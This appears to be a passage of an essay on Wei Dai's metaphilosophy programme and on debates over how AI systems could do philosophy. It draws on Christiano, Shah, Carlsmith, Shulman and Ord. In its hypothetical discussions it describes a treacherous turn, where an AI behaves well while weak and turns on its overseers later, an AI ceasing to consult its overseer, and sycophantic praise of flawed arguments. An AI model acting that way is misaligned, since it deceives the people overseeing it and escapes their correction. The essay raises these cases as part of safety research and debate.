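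Cleo Nardo discussed a related view in *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026). Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science in the way that mathematics is, and that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. He thinks it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers, using methods that overlap heavily with those of other sciences. Nardo inferred that, if Williamson is right, AIs able to automate the other sciences could automate philosophy too, perhaps with many copies working on parts of a problem at once. There would then be no special algorithm for philosophy to find. Still, Nardo thought Dai more likely to be right than Williamson. Dai had written in 2023 that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that it would be suspicious if the same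 AI methods suited both equally well.

A commenter on the post asked why, if philosophy is just another science, people have nothing even remotely like Solomonoff induction or set theory for it. None of the replies supplied such a theory, though one mentioned the philosopher Edward Zalta, who aims to formalise ontology, the study of what exists. Such work can show what follows from a set of axioms, but someone still has to choose the axioms. Another commenter attributed the difference to weaker feedback, since contradictions show up less readily in philosophy than in mathematics and philosophers seldom learn of their mistakes from the world. This fits the difficulty better than any claim about subject matter does, and it allows for differences of degree, since some parts of science also get very little feedback.

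### Ruthenis's definitions

Thane Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* (2024), which won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, tried to supply some of the missing formal definitions. Ruthenis sees finding new ontologies as the core of philosophical reasoning. An ontology here is a set of concepts that divides some part of the world into pieces people can study separately, such as molecules and reactions in chemistry or agents and trades in economics. A good ontology is compact, predicts accurately, and works for nearly everything in its domain. The theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston failed the last test because phlogiston needed positive weight to explain some experiments and negative weight to explain others.

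To make this precise, Ruthenis borrowed the idea of a natural latent from the researcher John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about a system, and let H be a short summary. H is a natural latent if, for every fact Lᵢ,

P(Lᵢ | H, all the other facts) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H)

Once you know the summary, you learn almost nothing more about any one detail from the others. For example, small patches of a spinning gear share the gear's speed and material. Beyond that, they have only local defects, which differ from patch to patch.

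Ruthenis then distinguished two kinds of thinking. Engineers and most scientists already have an H, and they use it to work out what the details imply for the whole or what the whole implies for the details. Philosophers have only the L and must find an H. They can use the formula to check a candidate, but they still need a way to come up with candidates. Ruthenis suggested trying divisions more or less at random and discarding the ones that fail, using plenty of examples and some shortcuts that people evidently have but nobody has identified. How to choose which facts go into L is also an open question. The essay therefore provides part of the evaluation step in Dai's three-part model but little of the proposing step.

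The definitions do offer an answer to Watanabe. Ruthenis relies on the hypothesis that any efficient reasoner would arrive at roughly the same concepts whatever its goals, because the world determines which information the details share. If so, two swans are more alike than a swan and a duckling. But this answer works best where there is something to predict. For the question of how to weigh one person's interests against another's, it is unclear what the detailed facts would be or what a summary of them would have to get right. An account of how people invented chemistry may not extend to the questions that worried Dai most.

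LessWrong's *Meta-Philosophy* index lists other work on formalising parts of the subject, including a 2018 post on metaphilosophical competence, but none of this work has produced a complete algorithm. Some recent writers start from AI systems instead of from a theory. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog asks how AIs could come to do philosophy well when nobody can generally verify the answers.

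### Dai's own estimates

In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Dai wrote that the white-box approach "may be the most promising approach", but he has never claimed that it was likely to succeed. He saw no strong evidence that solving metaphilosophy was beyond human ability, since so few people had tried. But he saw little reason for optimism, because nobody had made visible progress or found a clear hint about how to proceed. He thought people would probably have to become significantly smarter before they could solve the problems facing a white-box AI with high confidence.

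By 2019 Dai was describing the work as unlikely to succeed but very valuable if it did. He told commenters on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that he did not expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before someone built a human-level general AI. He also wanted to try because failure would be evidence of how hard the problem is. Without such evidence, he didn't know how to persuade people to accept sacrifices such as halting technological progress. He doubted that the evidence would persuade many of them either, so he saw this benefit, too, as unlikely but very valuable.

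Four years later, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai was still unsure how hard the problem was and wrote that he was "not making much progress on it by myself". He knew of one person who had an unpublished idea for making AIs philosophically competent and felt pretty sure it would work, but that person was too busy to write it up. One commenter asked for the idea even as rough notes. Another told Dai that more people might join him if he showed concrete progress, and that ten years of regular reports would have won him at least a small following. Dai's lack of progress is only modest evidence that the problem can't be solved, since he was working almost alone. In 2026 he was still discussing with Forethought, a research organisation, whether people need to solve the problem before they can trust AIs with crucial questions.

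## Comparison with copying philosophers and with leaving philosophy to the AI

Dai expected a white-box AI to be very hard to build, but he thought it would be easier to test than an AI that copied human philosophers. In the discussion under *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, he argued that builders with an explicit algorithm for philosophy could start by running it with little computing power. They could read the philosophy it produced, fix any bugs, and make it slightly stronger. With luck its philosophy would improve at each step, and the builders would know throughout that the AI was too weak to outsmart them.

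Dai didn't think the builders could do this with a black-box AI, because he believed that modelling a human mind accurately from the outside takes superhuman ability. A weaker AI's answers would be too poor for the builders to learn anything about how safe it would eventually be. A stronger one might already be dangerous, and he saw no reason why it wouldn't cause a disaster after becoming powerful but before becoming good at philosophy.

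### Testing a copied philosopher

One reader replied that builders could test the human part and the AI part separately. The human part would be whole brain emulations, computer simulations detailed enough to think as a particular person does, which human engineers would develop and check in the usual way. The AI would only have to care about the result of whatever program it was given, and its builders could test this with small programs they understood. The AI would then protect a group of emulated philosophers while they took as long as they needed.

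Dai had first mistaken this for a design in which the AI develops the emulations itself, and his testing objection is much weaker against the reader's version. He still doubted that a project that waited for accurate emulations would finish in time, because someone, possibly the researcher Carl Shulman, had persuaded him that crude emulations or brain-inspired AIs would probably arrive first. The reader agreed that waiting was risky but saw no realistic plan that avoided it.

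The longest reply came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote *AI safety via debate*. Dai had used one of Christiano's proposals as his example of a black-box design. Christiano defended two others. One is a system that answers questions as a human overseer eventually would. The other is a reinforcement learner, which learns to choose actions the overseer will score highly. He admitted the question-answerer was hard to test, but he thought both designs needed only human-level ability and might work with less.

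Dai answered that a person in the AI's position could ask, "What would I think if I were the overseer?" and rely on having philosophical abilities similar to the overseer's. An AI without such abilities would have to reconstruct them from scratch.

Christiano then asked Dai to imagine that he was the AI and that his overseer was a superintelligent alien with very different values. Christiano thought Dai could still serve the alien well by avoiding anything it would find terrible, gathering resources, and keeping the alien safe and in control of those resources. Dai agreed that he would probably behave like this while he was less intelligent than the alien. But the alien might come to trust him and make him smarter than itself. He might then decide that his model of the alien was as good as the alien itself, stop consulting it, and act on a version of its values that was slightly but disastrously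 wrong. The alien would have had little warning, because he had behaved well until then.

Christiano replied that a slightly less capable version would come before any dangerous one. If the earlier version could notice a flaw before any version could exploit it, it could warn the overseers. He recognised that this fails if the AI makes a treacherous turn, behaving well while it is weak and turning on its overseers once it is strong enough to succeed, because the earlier version would then keep quiet about the flaw. Christiano didn't see why his reinforcement learner would do this, and Dai didn't offer a specific reason. Dai expected failures in systems with a lot of computing power to be catastrophic quite often, and he distrusted theoretical arguments that a particular design was safe.

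Christiano asked why that distrust should count more against his designs than against a white-box one. He ranked normative AI as the most dangerous and put white-box AI somewhere in the middle. He thought the argument could only favour black-box designs, because nobody had yet argued that another kind of system could work. Dai's argument that a white-box design would be easier to test assumes that someone can write the algorithm, which nobody has done.

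The white-box approach also assumes that people can tell when the philosophy is getting better. Builders could inspect a white-box AI's reasoning as well as its conclusions, which is an advantage, but an AI that correctly followed a mistaken theory of philosophy would pass every check based on that theory. Language models have weakened Dai's claim about black-box systems, because they learn from human writing and give philosophical answers that people can criticise, and they didn't have to become superhuman first. His worry about an AI that behaves well at one level of ability and badly at the next remains unresolved.

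Christiano and Dai also disagreed about how many hard moral questions an AI would run into. Christiano guessed that an AI choosing among the plans available in 2013 would need to ask him about a dozen questions to secure more than 99 per cent of what he cared about. He thought even a billion questions would be manageable, though answering them would become a major human occupation. Dai thought the questions would slow a careful AI down and let less cautious competitors overtake it. For example, an AI might have reason to create many smaller AIs that learn from negative feedback, and a careful overseer might first want to know whether such feedback harms them. If Christiano's guess is about right, people can settle most questions as they arise, and the AI needs little philosophical ability of its own.

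### Whether a corrigible AI could help

In 2019, Dai discussed this possibility with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was writing a newsletter item about Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Shah was most optimistic about corrigible AI, if enough of the people overseeing it cared about philosophy.

Dai replied that they would also need protection from value corruption. Shah saw deliberate corruption as mainly an incentive problem, which policy work might solve. He expected overseers who cared about philosophy to worry about accidental corruption already. They could tell the AI about this concern, and a corrigible AI would take care not to change their values.

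This did not reassure Dai. AI companies compete for customers, so AIs would probably end up obeying their users, many of whom might not be cautious or interested in philosophy. If the AIs obeyed the companies instead, a few people would have enormous power, which could corrupt them in another way. Dai also pointed out that a corrigible AI has to consult people when it is unsure what they want, and its questions might corrupt them. For instance, an AI that asks someone to choose between two moral views has to describe both, and the wording may determine which one the person chooses. Shah suggested that the AI could first help its overseers develop a theory of value corruption, and hold back risky questions until then.

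Dai thought a solution to metaphilosophy would help more directly, because an AI that had one could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. It might also be able to undo past corruption. Shah asked why the overseers and a corrigible AI couldn't solve metaphilosophy together, since the work should be easier with the AI than without it. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people hadn't made much progress on it before building human-level AI, the AI probably wouldn't be much help.

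Shah saw two ways to read this. Dai might mean that AI couldn't help because metaphilosophy is too hard. But it would be just as hard whether or not people started early, so its difficulty was no reason to start early. Or Dai might mean that AI couldn't help because people hadn't tried to solve the problem themselves, and Shah saw no argument for that.

Dai also argued that AI might speed up technical work more than philosophy, widening the gap between what people can build and what they understand about how to use it. Scientists can safely rely on AI to speed up their research because they can check its work with experiments, but philosophers have no equivalent check. Companies may also spend more on technical ability because customers pay for it. Shah thought the gap might instead narrow, because AIs have plenty of philosophical writing to learn from and may have more room to improve on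 people, who are only just capable of philosophy. He also expected AIs developed in a broadly human-like way to have a human-like mix of abilities.

Dai accepted that this could happen, but he thought it risky to count on AIs acquiring an ability whose origin in humans is still unexplained. Shah called this a strong argument for Dai's position. He had already removed his optimistic forecast from the newsletter because he had no good arguments for it, though he remained optimistic.

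Dai also asked how people who hadn't solved metaphilosophy would know whether an AI was helping them with philosophy or leading them astray. This question is a better answer to Shah than the claim that AI couldn't help, since it gives people a reason to make some progress first even if an AI finishes the work. They need to understand enough to judge its proposals, but they don't need a complete algorithm. Dai also argued for starting early because any corruption that happened before the AI had a solution would probably never be reversed.

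### Judging answers that nobody can check

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, but he wrote *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) in a personal capacity. He agreed with Dai that philosophy helps people extend their concepts to unfamiliar situations, and that AIs will have to do a lot of this. By human-like philosophy, he meant the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He expected sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable of it by default, though perhaps later than people would like. His main worry was whether they would be disposed to do it. For example, an AI might be able to find the fatal objection to a user's argument and still praise the argument because its training had rewarded praise.

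Carlsmith also rejected the idea that developers must build AIs with exactly the right values, which they could trust to rule the universe. He therefore asked less of AI than Dai did of the one he imagined in 2013. But Carlsmith thought it might be unusually hard to get good philosophy from a capable AI, because people find philosophy, especially ethics, difficult to evaluate.

Bentham's Bulldog described two ways around this difficulty in an August 2026 guest post for Forethought. In one, the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to produce AIs somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan works only if the graders at every step can recognise philosophy better than their own. This is plausible for a few steps, since many people can see that Derek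 Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to match him.

Small chances of failure could add up. Suppose each generation of graders had a 95 per cent chance of passing on sound standards, and no later generation could repair a mistake. After twenty generations, the chance that the standards were still sound would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Later graders might catch earlier mistakes, but they might also inherit a blind spot from the graders who trained them. Fin Moorhouse, who interviews guests for Forethought's podcast, doubted that this kind of repeated evaluation works well enough.

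For the first step, Bentham's Bulldog wanted philosophers to grade reasoning without rewarding agreement, but would let them treat a sufficiently wrong conclusion as a sign of bad reasoning. This is sensible when an AI concludes that the Earth is flat. But a correct conclusion in ethics may at first seem just as absurd, and graders would then train the AI not to reach it. Speakers on a Forethought podcast raised the same concern, that selecting against moral conclusions people find weird could lock in something mediocre. Bentham's Bulldog also conceded that philosophical skill might not lead to a single answer, since the best possible Kantian, who bases ethics on duty, might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the best possible utilitarian.

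The other proposal came from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", which are general policies for forming beliefs. One constitution might favor intuitions about particular cases, and another simple general principles. The developers would compare the AIs on questions whose answers people can check, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the AIs that did best philosophical questions, and trust their answers.

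Shulman's plan assumes that the ways of reasoning that work best for checkable questions also work best for questions that can't be checked. Dai's work gives a reason to doubt this, since a Solomonoff reasoner would score very well on forecasting but could never believe that a box solves the halting problem. In ethics, two AIs could make identical forecasts even if only one of them treated people's reaction against the Repugnant Conclusion as evidence, and no forecasting test would show which was right. Bentham's Bulldog accepted that good reasoning might not be enough without the right starting intuitions, but hoped that training a superintelligence would remove common human biases, such as neglecting the size of a problem.

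Bentham's Bulldog gave about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He thought AIs would probably come closer to those answers than humans, even if they didn't reach them. He also suggested using several methods and trusting the answers they agreed on. Agreement would be good evidence if the methods failed in different ways, but much weaker evidence if every AI had learned its intuitions from the same human writing.

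### What present models can do

The evidence about present models' philosophical ability is thin. Bentham's Bulldog had the personal impression that their answers were worse than doctoral students' but better than most undergraduates'. David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks AI systems will eventually drive a significant share of philosophical research. But Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, also noted that journals were receiving many AI-generated papers of dubious quality.

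Yibo Meng and colleagues studied how philosophers' opinions changed over three years. They asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions and interviewed them about AI. According to Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, the participants increasingly recognised the formal competence of AI, but also drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have raised the standard to exclude machines, or learned from experience what the answers lacked. A study of opinions can't settle which, and the sample was small. Still, the result is awkward for the ladder plan, because philosophers like these would do its first grading.

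Other philosophers are trying to make the reasoning of AI systems easier to inspect. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) described Pensatura, a prototype he is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It coordinates AI tasks that look up sources, develop arguments and examine objections. For each argument, it records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and that claim is also open to objections. Pensatura saves this work so that later inquiries can challenge or extend it. It uses Lean, a proof checker, on arguments that someone has formalized. For now it covers only philosophical questions about AI research.

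Clay's system partly resembles the white-box idea, since people can see how each conclusion depends on its premises. In terms of Dai's three-part model, it keeps an unusually careful record of past arguments. But Lean checks only the logic. AI models do much of the judging of premises and objections, and nobody fully understands how those models reason.

### Delay

By 2026 Dai was putting more weight on delay. In a June interview for Forethought, he and Moorhouse discussed whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. In July he published *The Long (Self-)Correction*, which argues that humans can't safely build or oversee powerful AIs, or serve as the model for their values. This argument counts against copying philosophers as well as against corrigible AI, since a perfect copy of a person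 would share that person's faults.

For his list, Dai chose faults that he thought would be hard to fix even with help from AI. They include the lack of a workable moral theory and a tendency to treat morality as a competition for status, which in most places discourages careful philosophy. Another is that people don't understand the nature of philosophy, so they don't know even in principle how to correct many of the other faults. Metaphilosophy therefore remains part of his programme, but as one of several things people need to work on before they build a superintelligence.

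He was hopeful because people seem to have made moral and philosophical progress over a very long time, for reasons he called mysterious. They may continue to improve if they preserve the conditions that allowed this progress and give nobody the power to derail it permanently. One commenter thought the progress came from many people with different blind spots sharing ideas and correcting one another, and feared that a few very prolific AIs would come to dominate that exchange. Another thought technology explained the progress by making decent behaviour less of a sacrifice and more rewarding, and cited the treatment of animals as evidence that people themselves had changed little. If this commenter is right, a long delay would not by itself make people wiser.

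A third commenter argued that the real obstacle was poor large-scale coordination, which Dai had mentioned only in passing. Any long delay would require good coordination. Christiano had made a related point in 2013. He said that without time pressure, the safest course would be for unaided humans to think for a very long time before using AI at all, but that this seemed "quite an alien scenario".

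Toby Ord, a philosopher whose book *The Precipice* discusses a long reflection, replied that he agreed with Dai so much that he didn't see their ideas as alternatives. He would include Dai's corrections in the long reflection, along with scientific research into what humanity could achieve and the drawbacks of each path. He had always imagined the reflection happening before superintelligence. In an ideally managed world, he would want people to develop narrower and safer tools, such as programs that prove theorems, and delay the most dangerous technologies until they understood the risks. He thought the reflection should ideally last thousands of years.

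Ord wanted humanity to protect itself from the most urgent dangers before it began to reflect. Dai thought people couldn't be secure until they had largely corrected their own faults, because these could send the reflection in the wrong direction or lead people to end it too early. Ord expected such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, as he believed people had done over the past three thousand years without any formal plan. He sympathized with Dai's view but wasn't fully convinced, and he wasn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement.
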